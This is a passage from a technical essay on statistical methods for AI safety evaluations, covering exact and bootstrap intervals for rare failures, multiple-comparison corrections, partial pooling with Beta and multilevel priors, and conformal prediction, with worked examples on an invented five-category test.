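| Wilson | 91% | 96% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 91% | 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 99% |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | 99% | 96% |

At a true rate of 1%, 50 items contain no failures 61% of the time, and the normal interval then contains only zero. The Wilson and Beta intervals make a less serious error. They miss when two or more items fail and the lower limit rises just above 1%, which makes the model look worse than it is. The Jeffreys prior can err in the dangerous direction, making the model look safer than it is. It gives B2 an upper limit of 4.9%, so at a true rate of 5% its interval would fall entirely below the true rate 7.7% of the time. The exact method seems the best choice for an upper bound that has to hold, since its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate.

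The percentile bootstrap also gives B2 an interval of zero width, since it can only redraw passes. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, tested a fix that adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data, then resamples all n + 2 observations. For B2, drawing 52 items from a set with one failure gives an interval from 0% to 5.8%.

Anglin's simulations used 10 to 250 observations and success rates from 50% to 95%, so the lowest failure rate was 5%. At that rate, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage, while the repaired one consistently did. The table suggests that the repaired bootstrap also works at a 1% failure rate, at least with 50 items. An exact interval is simpler for a single category, but the repair is useful for scores that have no exact formula.

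The repair also affects the averages, because the variance formula in the previous section treated B2 as if it contributed no error. If B2 instead gets the variance of a category with a rate of 1/52, the half-width of domain B's category average rises from 2.8 to 3.1 points, and that of the total from 2.0 to 2.2. The pooled average hardly changes, because B2 has only 5% of the weight.

### Small categories with related items

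All these intervals assume that items are independent. If B2's 50 items were really 10 requests with five versions of each, the testers could not estimate the correlation within requests, because without any failures they cannot see whether versions fail together. They can still get a valid bound by counting each request as one observation. Zero failures in 10 requests gives an upper bound of 25.9%, compared with 5.8% if all 50 items are independent.

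When there are enough failures to estimate the correlation, Anglin recommends using the Wilson formula with an effective sample size, which is n divided by the design effect and multiplied by (1.96/t)². Here t is the value from Student's t distribution that corresponds to 1.96, and it is larger than 1.96 when there are few clusters. In her simulation of 20 people with about 30 texts each, a close relative of the Wilson interval had 93.0% coverage with the design effect alone and 94.7% with the t correction added.

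Bowyer and colleagues were more pessimistic. They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for small clustered datasets, and in their simulation only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage. But they did not test Anglin's adjustment, only the clustered standard error and methods that ignored the clusters. Anglin's setting was also easier in one respect, because she fixed the correlation at a moderate 0.1.

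### Very rare failures

A failure rate of one in a million still matters for a model that answers millions of requests a day, but showing by sampling that the rate is lower would take about three million responses without a failure. Researchers have tried to learn more from each response by using the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. These methods estimate the chance of failure on one fixed prompt, so they do not remove the uncertainty from testing only some prompts.

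*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound that holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability that a response starts with a given sequence of tokens is the product of those tokens' probabilities.

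The method counts a response as harmful once a checker labels its opening harmful, whatever follows. So when a search of the tree finds a harmful opening, it can add the probability of every response that starts that way. If it finds two separate openings with probabilities of 3 in 10 million and 1 in 10 million, the model's chance of a harmful response is at least 4 in 10 million.

The tree is far too large to search completely, so the team guides the search with a direction associated with harm. They compute it by averaging the model's internal activations over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, then taking the difference. The search extends the openings that have a high probability and activations close to that direction. If the direction is poor, the bound is still valid but lower than it could be.

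The team tested four harmful or borderline prompts on two small open-weight models, with five temperatures and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per run. The lower bounds ranged from 0 to about 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, so the Clopper-Pearson intervals had a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit between 3.8% and 28.4%. Those upper limits are high partly because 1,000 tokens yield few responses, between about 11 and 95 judging by the limits.

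The bounds are still far apart. In the run with the highest lower bound, the upper bound was 10%, about 75,000 times as high. The tree search can prove that a harmful response is possible, but to prove that it is rare, the search would have to find harmless responses that together account for nearly all of the probability. The bound also depends on the accuracy of the checker. For three of the prompts, the checker used only a short list of terms, so a response could count as harmful even if it surrounded one of them with warnings.

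Importance sampling gives an estimate of the probability itself. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version of it, sample responses from that version, and correct for the change. If q(x) is the unsafe version's probability of response x, p(x) is the original's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from K responses is

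(1/K) Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x).

A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

These estimates have no guaranteed bound. If the original model has a way of failing that the unsafe version rarely produces, the sample will probably contain no example of it. The estimate will then be too low, with no sign of the error in the data. The reference values were uncertain too, since 10 harmful responses in 10,000 give an exact interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Outsiders can apply the method only to models whose weights are public.

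Angell and colleagues also show how much a single response per prompt can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. (The second figure counts every request that failed at least once, so it is not a failure rate.)

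The wording of a request mattered even more. The team estimated the failure probability for 25 rewordings of each request. For one request, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. A very low bound for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about its category.

Angell and colleagues use the formula 1 − F(τ)ⁿ for the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above τ, where F(τ) is the share of prompts at or below τ. If 1% of prompts exceed τ, 100 new prompts will include at least one of them 63% of the time. In their test, estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But they seem to have split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. Predicting the worst case among entirely new requests is probably harder.

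### Pass thresholds

Developers often use category scores to decide whether a model passes. Suppose a category has 50 items and a model passes if its observed failure rate is below 5%, which allows up to two failures. A model with a true failure rate of 10%, twice the limit, would then pass 11% of the time.

A stricter rule passes a category only if its exact one-sided 95% upper bound is below the limit. Under this rule, a model at or above the limit passes at most 5% of the time. But no model can pass with 50 items, since even a perfect record leaves a bound of 5.8%. Larger categories allow some failures, which helps models that really are safe:

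| Items | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% |

The testers have to choose the number of items in advance. If they start with 59 and extend the category to 93 whenever exactly one item fails, a model with a true failure rate of 5% gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%.

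### Reading many categories at once

Suppose five categories have 50 items each and the model fails on 5% of requests in every category. There is a 42% chance that at least one category shows a failure rate of 10% or more, and a 33% chance that at least one shows no failures. On average, the highest observed rate is 8.7% and the lowest is 1.8%. Readers would mistake these chance differences for strengths and weaknesses of the model.

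Ordinary intervals do not fully solve this, because each has its own chance of error. The probability that all of them contain their targets, called simultaneous coverage, is only 77% for five independent 95% intervals and 54% for 12.

The Bonferroni method guarantees simultaneous coverage of at least 95% by dividing the permitted error among the intervals. With five categories, each gets a 99% bound. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most 5 × 1% = 5%, however the errors depend on each other. In the invented evaluation, the exact upper bounds change as follows:

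| Category | Observed rate | 95% upper bound on its own | Upper bound with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| A2 | 8% | 14.0% | 16.6% |
| B1 | 1% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| B2 | 0% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| B3 | 10% | 19.9% | 24.2% |

B2 would need 77 clean items instead of 50 to bring its bound back down to 5.8%, and a claim of less than 1% would need 459 clean items instead of 299. Assuming independence would lower B2's bound only from 8.80% to 8.76%.

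If the aim is only to decide which categories pass, Holm's method protects against false passes as well as Bonferroni does and never passes fewer categories. For each category, the testers calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly at the limit. They compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on. They stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and only the categories before it pass.

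With a limit of 8.5%, the p-values are practically 0 for B1, 0.005 for A1, 0.012 for B2, 0.52 for A2 and 0.75 for B3. B1 and A1 pass under either method. B2 fails under Bonferroni, which requires 0.01, but passes under Holm, which requires 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017 for the third-smallest p-value. But Holm's method does not lower B2's upper bound, so it is less useful for a published table of intervals.

A maximum-statistic bootstrap can produce narrower intervals if the categories share their errors, for example because the same jailbreak templates appear in all of them:

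1. Resample the data, drawing whole templates so that the correlation between categories remains.
2. For each category, divide the change in its rate by its standard error, and record the largest absolute value across the categories.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and find the 95th percentile of the recorded values, c.
4. Report each rate as r ± c standard errors.

For five large independent categories, the critical value c is about 2.57, close to Bonferroni's 2.58. It falls to 1.96 when the errors are perfectly correlated, so the improvement over Bonferroni depends on how correlated the categories' errors are. The maximum can also include domains and the total, but keeping all the levels consistent takes further work.

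The method fails for B2, whose standard error is zero. Adding invented observations would fix that, but Anglin tested this only for single intervals. Exact bounds with a Bonferroni correction are therefore safer when some categories have only a few failures.

### The worst category

Some evaluations report the highest category rate as a separate score. In the invented evaluation, this is B3's 10%. This score tends to overestimate the highest true rate if the categories are similar. In the example of five categories with true rates of 5%, the highest observed rate averages 8.7%. The category with the highest observed rate may also not have the highest true rate. B3's observed rate is only two points above A2's, and the standard error of that difference is about five points.

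An upper bound for the highest true failure rate needs no correction. The 95% bound for the category that is truly the worst is too low at most 5% of the time, and the largest of the five bounds is at least as high as that one. So, with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most 19.9% in every category. A rule that releases a model only if every category passes also needs no correction, because a model with one unsafe category can be released only if that category passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time.

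Good models can fail under such a rule, though. With 181 items per category and a true failure rate of 1% in every category, a model passes any one category 96% of the time but all five only 83% of the time.

A lower bound for the highest true rate does need correction, because any of the five categories could produce a high value by chance. With Bonferroni, the highest lower bound is 3.0%, from A2, which has twice as many items as B3. The data therefore show that at least one category has a true rate above 3.0%, but not that B3 does.

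Picking out the best category causes the opposite error. If the true rate is 6% in five categories of 50 items, there is a 21% chance that at least one has no failures, and its uncorrected bound of 5.8% is then below the truth. A developer who always highlights the best category would therefore make a false claim 21% of the time, instead of the intended 5% at most. Simultaneous bounds prevent this, because if all of them hold, the selected one holds too. Testers can also write new items for the selected category and calculate an ordinary interval from only those items, since their results played no part in the selection. Partial pooling, the subject of the next section, narrows the intervals and pulls extreme rates towards the others.

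### Whether to correct

The argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is strongest when someone searches the whole table for something to report, or makes a claim about several categories together. For example, the claim that the failure rate is below its stated bound in each of five categories is false if any one of the bounds is wrong.

The case for correction is weaker when each category supports its own decision. If one team handles self-harm and another handles fraud, the self-harm team needs to know how often its own bound will be wrong, and that doesn't depend on whether the test also covers fraud. Correction would also make each bound depend on how the designers divided up the test. If they split B1 in two, there would be six categories, and B2's Bonferroni bound would rise from 8.8% to 9.1% without any new information about B2.

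Whether correction errs on the side of caution also depends on the decision. It raises the upper bound used to claim that a model is safe, which is cautious, but it also makes testers less likely to raise an alarm about a real problem. Suppose they raise an alarm when 50 items give significant evidence, at the 5% level, that a category's failure rate is above 5%. Six failures are enough without correction, but eight are needed with a Bonferroni correction over five categories. If the true rate in one category is 15%, the chance of an alarm there falls from 78% to 48%.

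If all five categories are exactly at the limit, however, the uncorrected rule raises at least one false alarm 18% of the time, and the corrected rule less than 2%. If a false alarm only means testing another batch of items, the uncorrected rule seems clearly better. If an alarm automatically blocks a release, the choice is harder, and the testers should make it before they see the results.

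## Should categories borrow strength from one another?

Each category's bounds in the previous section use only that category's items, so B2's upper bound is 5.8% no matter how the model performs on the other 950 items. But all five categories test the same model, with the same safety training, so its results in four of them are probably some evidence about the fifth.

Separate estimates don't use that evidence, and give 0% for B2 and 10% for B3. Complete pooling assumes every category has the same true failure rate, and gives all of them 3.7% ± 1.2. The results contradict that assumption, since five equal rates would produce differences this large in fewer than one evaluation in a thousand. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each category's rate towards the others, and moves it further if the category has few items or the categories seem alike.

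### A prior worth 50 items

In the simplest version, a Beta(a, b) prior describes how true failure rates vary from category to category. After k failures in n items, the distribution for that category becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* + *b* items, of which *a* are failures. A Beta(2, 48) prior adds 50 items with 2 failures, a rate of 4%. This moves the estimate halfway from the observed rate to 4% for a category with 50 items, but only a ninth of the way for a category with 400.

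| Category | Observed rate | Estimate with the prior | Exact 95% upper bound, no pooling | 95% upper bound with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (20/400) | 5% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| A2 (8/100) | 8% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 10.3% |
| B1 (4/400) | 1% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| B2 (0/50) | 0% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| B3 (5/50) | 10% | 7.0% | 19.9% | 11.6% |

The estimate of 2.0% for B2 is more believable than zero. The highest observed rate tends to be too high, and pooling also reduces this error. In the earlier example of five categories with true rates of 5%, a prior centred on 5% and worth 50 items would lower the average highest rate from 8.7% to just under 7%.

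The total (the category average) also changes, from 4.8% ± 2.0 to 4.4% ± 1.5. It is lower mainly because B3 falls by more than B2 rises, and its interval is narrower because the prior counts as additional data.

### How the prior's weight changes the answer

Nobody collected those 50 extra items, so the weight of the prior needs some justification. Here are the results for three priors with the same mean of 4%:

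| Prior | Weight in items | B2 estimate | B2 upper bound | B3 estimate | B3 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.4, 9.6) | 10 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Beta(2, 48) | 50 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| Beta(8, 192) | 200 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 7.7% |

B3's upper bound halves between the first row and the last, while B2's rises. The weakest prior gives B2 a bound of 2.8%, less than half the exact bound, so a prior with little weight is not always conservative. The bound is this low because Beta(0.4, 9.6) puts a lot of its probability on rates very close to zero, and 50 items without a failure fit such rates well.

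The five categories provide only a little evidence about the prior's weight. A large weight is implausible if their rates differ a lot, but the results are only 2.7 times as probable with a weight of 50 as with a weight of 10, and 4.4 times as probable with 50 as with 200. These ratios are too small to rule out 10 or 200.

Empirical Bayes chooses the prior that best fits the data and then treats it as known. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues use it in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* to share information between coding tasks with only a few attempts each. It works better with many groups, such as the hundreds of tasks in a benchmark, than with five. A full Bayesian analysis instead puts a prior on the weight and averages over its plausible values, which usually gives wider intervals.

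### Multilevel models

A Beta prior treats all categories alike. A multilevel model can also allow for domains and for differences between items. It usually works with log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, so the effects can simply be added. If item i belongs to category j in domain d, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure, the model is

yᵢ ~ Bernoulli(πᵢ)

logit(πᵢ) = μ + δ_d + γⱼ + uᵢ

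δ_d ~ Normal(0, σ²_domain), γⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²_category), uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²_item).

Here μ is the overall level, and the other terms are the domain's, category's and item's departures from it. The standard deviations control the pooling. If σ_category is close to zero, all categories in a domain have nearly the same rate. If it is very large, the model estimates each category almost separately. The analyst also sets priors for μ and the standard deviations.

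Software then produces several thousand posterior draws, each of which is one complete set of values for all these quantities, in proportion to how plausible it is given the results. The intervals come from the draws as follows:

1. In each draw, calculate every category's failure rate.
2. Combine these rates into domain and total scores with the chosen weights.
3. For each score, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles over all the draws.

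Each total comes from the category rates in the same draw, so the levels agree within every draw. To compare B2 with B1, the analyst calculates the difference in each draw and looks at the distribution of the differences.

In the first step, the failure rate for new items is the average of πᵢ over possible items, which is easy to confuse with the failure probability of an item with uᵢ = 0. An item with log-odds of −3 fails 4.7% of the time. If the items' log-odds vary around −3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the average failure rate is 9.7%, because the hard items raise the average more than the easy ones lower it.

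Estimating the variation between items, σ_item, again requires repeated runs. The shape of the variation also matters. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek modelled repeated runs of AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and Toolathlon, a test of AI agents that use software tools. A model that allowed extra variation between runs fitted both much better than one with only binomial variation. The invented evaluation has only two domains, so the estimate of σ_domain would depend almost entirely on its prior.

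### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released a software package for fitting hierarchical statistical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the package on tests of ability. In the simplest demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated rates of correct answers, from a statistical model with an overall level and a term for each domain, were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%).

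These intervals are practically the same as the ordinary 95% intervals, which are 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. With thousands of items, the two domains have little to borrow from each other. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the usual standard errors are much narrower and could make readers overconfident, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval.

The overall score differs much more. The average over all 8,025 answers is about 78%, while the model's overall level lies halfway between the two domains, and its interval spans both domains' intervals. Luettgau and colleagues call the 78% an overestimate caused by the larger number of reasoning questions. It seems more accurate to say that the two figures estimate different quantities. The average gives every item equal weight, while the model treats coding and reasoning as a sample of two from a population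 of domains, which is why its interval is so wide.

The priors in this analysis would need to change for a small safety test. Luettgau and colleagues describe them as mildly informative, but the prior for the standard deviation between domains has a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds. The estimates for coding and reasoning were still 1.8 apart because thousands of answers outweighed the prior. When failure rates are around 4%, a standard deviation of 0.1 between categories is about as strong as a Beta prior worth 2,600 items. It would move B3's estimate from 10% to 4.1%. The fitted standard deviation can rise if the categories clearly differ, but Beta(2, 48) corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8, and 37 failures probably could not move it that far.

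Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two AI models' performance as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule would be risky for small categories. With a uniform prior, B1's interval of 0.4% to 2.5% lies inside B2's interval of 0.05% to 7.0%, although B2's true rate could be several times B1's. A safer test is whether nearly all the posterior draws of the difference fall within a margin too small to matter.

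### Does pooling help with small datasets?

The case for partial pooling is strongest when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four methods that use progressively more of an evaluation's structure: simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a bootstrap over clusters, and multilevel Bayesian models. It applies them in three use cases, two with question-and-answer benchmarks and one with an agent benchmark, where it also examines the effect of scarcer data.

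The methods that ignored the structure gave biased estimates, which could make two models appear to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The multilevel models gave less biased estimates on the question-and-answer benchmarks and the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

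Stability is useful, but it is weaker evidence than coverage because a prior makes estimates more stable whether or not it is right. An estimate fixed at 4%, for example, would never move. Testing coverage requires simulations with known true rates. In such simulations, D'Oro and colleagues found that a hierarchical bootstrap reached 95% coverage without any prior.

### A set of priors

If several priors are defensible, one solution is to use all of them and report the range of results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HIP-LLM. Each domain has a Beta prior for its categories, with a mean μ and a weight ν, which have their own priors, Beta(a, b) for μ and Gamma(c, d) for ν. The analyst specifies a range for each of a, b, c and d instead of a single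 value. The method then calculates the posterior for many combinations of these values and reports the lowest and highest results.

The paper's introductory example is a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. With a Beta(α, β) prior, where α and β can each be anything from 1 to 3, the estimated chance of heads is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β). The paper gives a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for this estimate, but the extreme priors, Beta(1, 3) and Beta(3, 1), give 0.29 and 0.43. The main method may also give ranges that are too narrow, because in the paper's experiments it samples 160 combinations of a, b, c and d for each domain and could miss the extremes.

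For the invented evaluation, suppose the analyst accepts any Beta prior with a mean between 2% and 6% and a weight between 10 and 200 items. B2's 95% upper bound then ranges from 1.7% to 7.2%, and B3's from 5.7% to 16.1%. The higher figure is the relevant one for a safety claim. Under every prior in the set, there is at least a 95% posterior probability that B2's failure rate is below 7.2%. But the range from 1.7% to 7.2% does not have a 95% chance of containing the true rate, and using a set of priors does not guarantee coverage. B3's highest bound is below the exact bound of 19.9% because no prior in the set has a mean above 6%.

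HIP-LLM can also report the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. With the Beta(2, 48) prior, the chance that another 50 items in B2 would all pass is 44%. Over the whole set of priors, it ranges from 11% to 89%. So unless the analyst has good reasons for a particular prior, they can predict almost nothing definite about the next 50 items from the 50 that passed.

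Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on simulated data with four categories of 100 to 1,000 items and a true total success rate of 58.6%. When all methods were given the correct weights, separate Beta estimates with uniform priors missed the total by 0.8 percentage points, and a multilevel model of the HiBayES kind missed it by 1.1. HIP-LLM produces a range of estimates, which missed it by 0.4 to 1.2 points. All the 90% intervals contained the true value. These figures seem to come from a single simulated dataset, so the ranking means little, but there is no sign in them that pooling improves the total when even the smallest category has 100 items.

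HIP-LLM shares information only within a domain, under the assumption that success at coding, for example, is no evidence about law. In the invented evaluation, B3 would then borrow only from B1 and B2, the two safest categories, which would probably lower its estimate further. Rates can differ widely even within a domain. In the study, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another, both in the reasoning domain.

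### Hiding a dangerous category

Such differences are the main objection to partial pooling in safety work. Pooling lowers the estimates for categories with high failure rates, which are the ones testers most need to find. If the limit for B3 were 12%, it would pass on its pooled bound of 11.6% but fail on its exact bound of 19.9%.

The coverage of the bounds shows how serious the problem is. For a category with 50 items, the chance that the 95% upper bound is at least as high as the true rate is:

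| True failure rate | Exact bound, no pooling | Bound with the Beta(2, 48) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 92% |
| 10% | 97% | 75% |
| 15% | 95% | 48% |

If a category's true rate is 15%, the pooled bound is too low more than half the time. This can happen even when the Bayesian analysis is correct. If true rates vary between categories as Beta(2, 48) describes, the pooled bound holds in 95% of categories on average. About 68% of categories have rates below 4.7%, where the bound never fails, and only one in 300 has a rate above 15%. The errors are therefore concentrated in the few most dangerous categories. A developer who cares about average accuracy may accept this, but pooling is a poor choice if one unsafe category can cause serious harm.

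Partial pooling also assumes that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect any particular category to be worse than the others. If B3 contained a new type of attack that the safety training did not cover, the results in the other categories would be weak evidence about B3.

### Heavier tails, model checks and unpooled bounds

One remedy is a prior that allows for occasional extreme categories. In a multilevel model, this can mean replacing the normal distribution for γⱼ with a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. For the Beta example, the analyst could assume that 90% of categories follow Beta(2, 48) and that the other 10% could have any failure rate with equal probability. The estimates for a 50-item category would then change as follows:

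| Failures in 50 items | Beta(2, 48) | Mixture of 90% Beta(2, 48) and 10% uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| 10 (20%) | 12.0% | 16.6% |
| 15 (30%) | 17.0% | 30.4% |

The mixture almost stops pooling a category with 15 failures, because such a category is very unlikely to come from Beta(2, 48). B3's five failures are not unusual enough to have this effect, and its upper bound rises only from 11.6% to 12.2%. Heavier tails therefore help much more with extreme categories than with moderately bad ones.

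Model checks have the same limitation. A simple check calculates how often the fitted model would produce a category at least as bad as the observed one. Under Beta(2, 48), a 50-item category has five or more failures 11% of the time, so B3's result is not unusual. A check that flags results with a probability below 5% would flag seven or more failures. It would still miss 36% of categories with a true failure rate of 15%.

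Comparing whole statistical models can reveal other problems. On GAIA, a test for AI agents, most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues found that a statistical model with a separate success rate for each task predicted the results better than one without. But their criterion measures predictive accuracy over the whole dataset, so a poor fit in one small category may hardly affect it.

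Another check is whether different methods agree. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in agent benchmarks comes from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks. Its Bayesian models put this share at 1% to 11%, while a method that assumes no particular distribution put it at 40% to 57%. The paper favors the Bayesian estimates and suggests that uneven group sizes distorted the others. But it recommends relying on a ranking of the sources of variation only if all its methods agree. If they disagree, it recommends concluding that the benchmark has too little data to rank them.

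The most reliable protection is to report the unpooled bound beside the pooled one. Pooled estimates are less affected by chance, so they are better for describing the typical category, ranking categories or deciding where to test next. The exact unpooled bound is better for deciding whether a particular category passes a limit, because its coverage does not depend on the other categories or on a prior.

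A large gap between the two bounds also shows where the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. More testing can narrow the gap. If B3 had another 150 items with the same failure rate, its exact bound would fall from 19.9% to 14.2%, while its pooled bound would rise from 11.6% to 11.9%.

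## What does conformal prediction guarantee about an evaluation result?

The intervals so far depend on a statistical model of the failures, such as independent items within a category or a prior for category rates. Conformal prediction needs no such model. It measures how wrong predictions were in past cases and uses those errors to build a range that contains the outcome of a new case with a stated probability. It assumes only that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s, and it has become popular in machine learning because it works with any AI model, any distribution of results and any sample size. However, these ranges are prediction intervals for one new observation and don't bound the underlying failure rate, which evaluators usually want to know.

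### The procedure

The most common version is split conformal prediction. The analyst divides the past cases into two parts, using one to fit a rule for making predictions and the other, the calibration set, to measure the rule's errors. Each calibration case gets a nonconformity score, which is a number that is larger when the outcome disagrees more with the prediction. The absolute difference between the two is a common choice. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α (0.10 for a 90% guarantee), the steps are:

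1. Calculate the nonconformity score of each calibration case.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is the threshold, q.
4. For a new case, report all the outcomes whose nonconformity score would be at most q. If the scores are absolute differences, this is the prediction ± q.

Suppose testers want an early estimate of a new model's score on the invented evaluation. They first run a fixed selection of 200 items and use the failure rate on those to predict the pooled average over all 1,000. This rule has no parameters to fit, so the testers can use all 19 earlier models for which they have full results as the calibration set. For 16 of them, the short test was within 1.3 percentage points of the full score, and for the other three it was off by 1.5, 1.9 and 2.8 points.

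For a 90% guarantee, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 1.9 points. If the new model fails on 7 of the 200 items, or 3.5%, the interval for its full score is 1.6% to 5.4%. For a 95% guarantee, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest error, 2.8 points, and the interval is 0.7% to 6.3%.

### Why the guarantee holds

If the new model and the other 19 are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new model's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20. It is within the 90% threshold exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

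In general, the probability is k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α, because k was rounded up, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only increase the probability.

The coverage does not depend on how well the short test predicts the full score. If it predicted badly, the past errors would be larger and the interval wider, but the coverage would be the same. The guarantee holds only if the new model is like the 19 earlier ones, and a later section covers what happens when it is not.

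This guarantee, called marginal coverage, averages over both the new case and the calibration set (*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, 2025). The next section examines whether coverage can also hold within each category.

### A new observation or an underlying rate

The interval in the example is for the score the new model will get on these 1,000 items, so the testers can check it by running the other 800. It is not an interval for the failure rate on new items, because it leaves out the full score's sampling error (± 1.2 points for the invented evaluation).

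Using items as the calibration cases does not solve this problem. Suppose the testers give each of the 1,000 items a nonconformity score of 0 if it passed and 1 if it failed. For a 95% guarantee, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k = ⌈1,001 × 0.95⌉ = 951. Since 963 items passed, the threshold is 0, and the conformal set for the next item contains only "pass".

This set does not prove that the failure rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 6%, the testers would still see 49 or fewer failures, and therefore get the same set, about 8% of the time. The next item would then fail with a probability of 6%. This does not violate the guarantee, because in the other 92% of evaluations the set contains both "pass" and "fail" and cannot be wrong. Category B3, with 45 passes in 50 items, gets a set with both outcomes even at 90%, because k is 46, so its set is valid but gives no information.

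To get a conformal bound on a category score or a total, the calibration cases must themselves be scores of that kind. The choice of cases determines what the bound predicts:

- The totals of other models give a bound on the total of a new model.
- The B3 scores of other models give a bound on a new model's B3 score.
- The totals from repeated runs of one model give a bound on its total in another run.
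- The scores of tested categories give a bound on the score of another category, if the categories are exchangeable.

A total from 1,000 items is only one calibration case. Large evaluations can therefore have very small calibration sets.

### How many cases are needed

If k is larger than n, no past error has the required rank and the interval is infinite. A two-sided interval based on absolute errors is finite only if n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which means at least 9 cases for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With only six earlier models, a developer can get at most a 6/7, or 86%, guarantee. If the analyst calibrates the upper and lower limits separately, allowing each a miss rate of α/2, the minimums rise to 19 cases for 90% and 39 for 95%.

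Coverage also varies more from one calibration set to another when the sets are small. If many teams each collected their own calibration set, some would by chance get a threshold that was too low and others one that was too high. The 90% is the average coverage over all the teams. When the calibration cases are independent draws from the same distribution and their scores have no ties, the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits this result to Vovk. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a closely related bound that also allows for ties.

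With 50 cases and a 90% guarantee, the distribution is Beta(46, 5), which has a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. About 43% of calibration sets would produce coverage below 90%. The table shows how much coverage varies for other sizes:

| Calibration cases | Rank used for 90% | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
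| 9 | 9 | 9.0 points | 23% | 13% |
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 20% | 8% |
| 50 | 46 | 4.1 points | 11% | 2% |
| 500 | 451 | 1.3 points | under 0.1% | practically 0% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the average coverage across calibration sets. The lower tail of the coverage distribution shows how often a calibration set gives low coverage. An analyst can guard against this by using a higher-ranked calibration error as the cutoff. With 50 calibration cases, using the 49th smallest error instead of the 46th gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this kind of calculation to Wilks's tolerance limits, a classical method for finding a range that contains a given share of a population.

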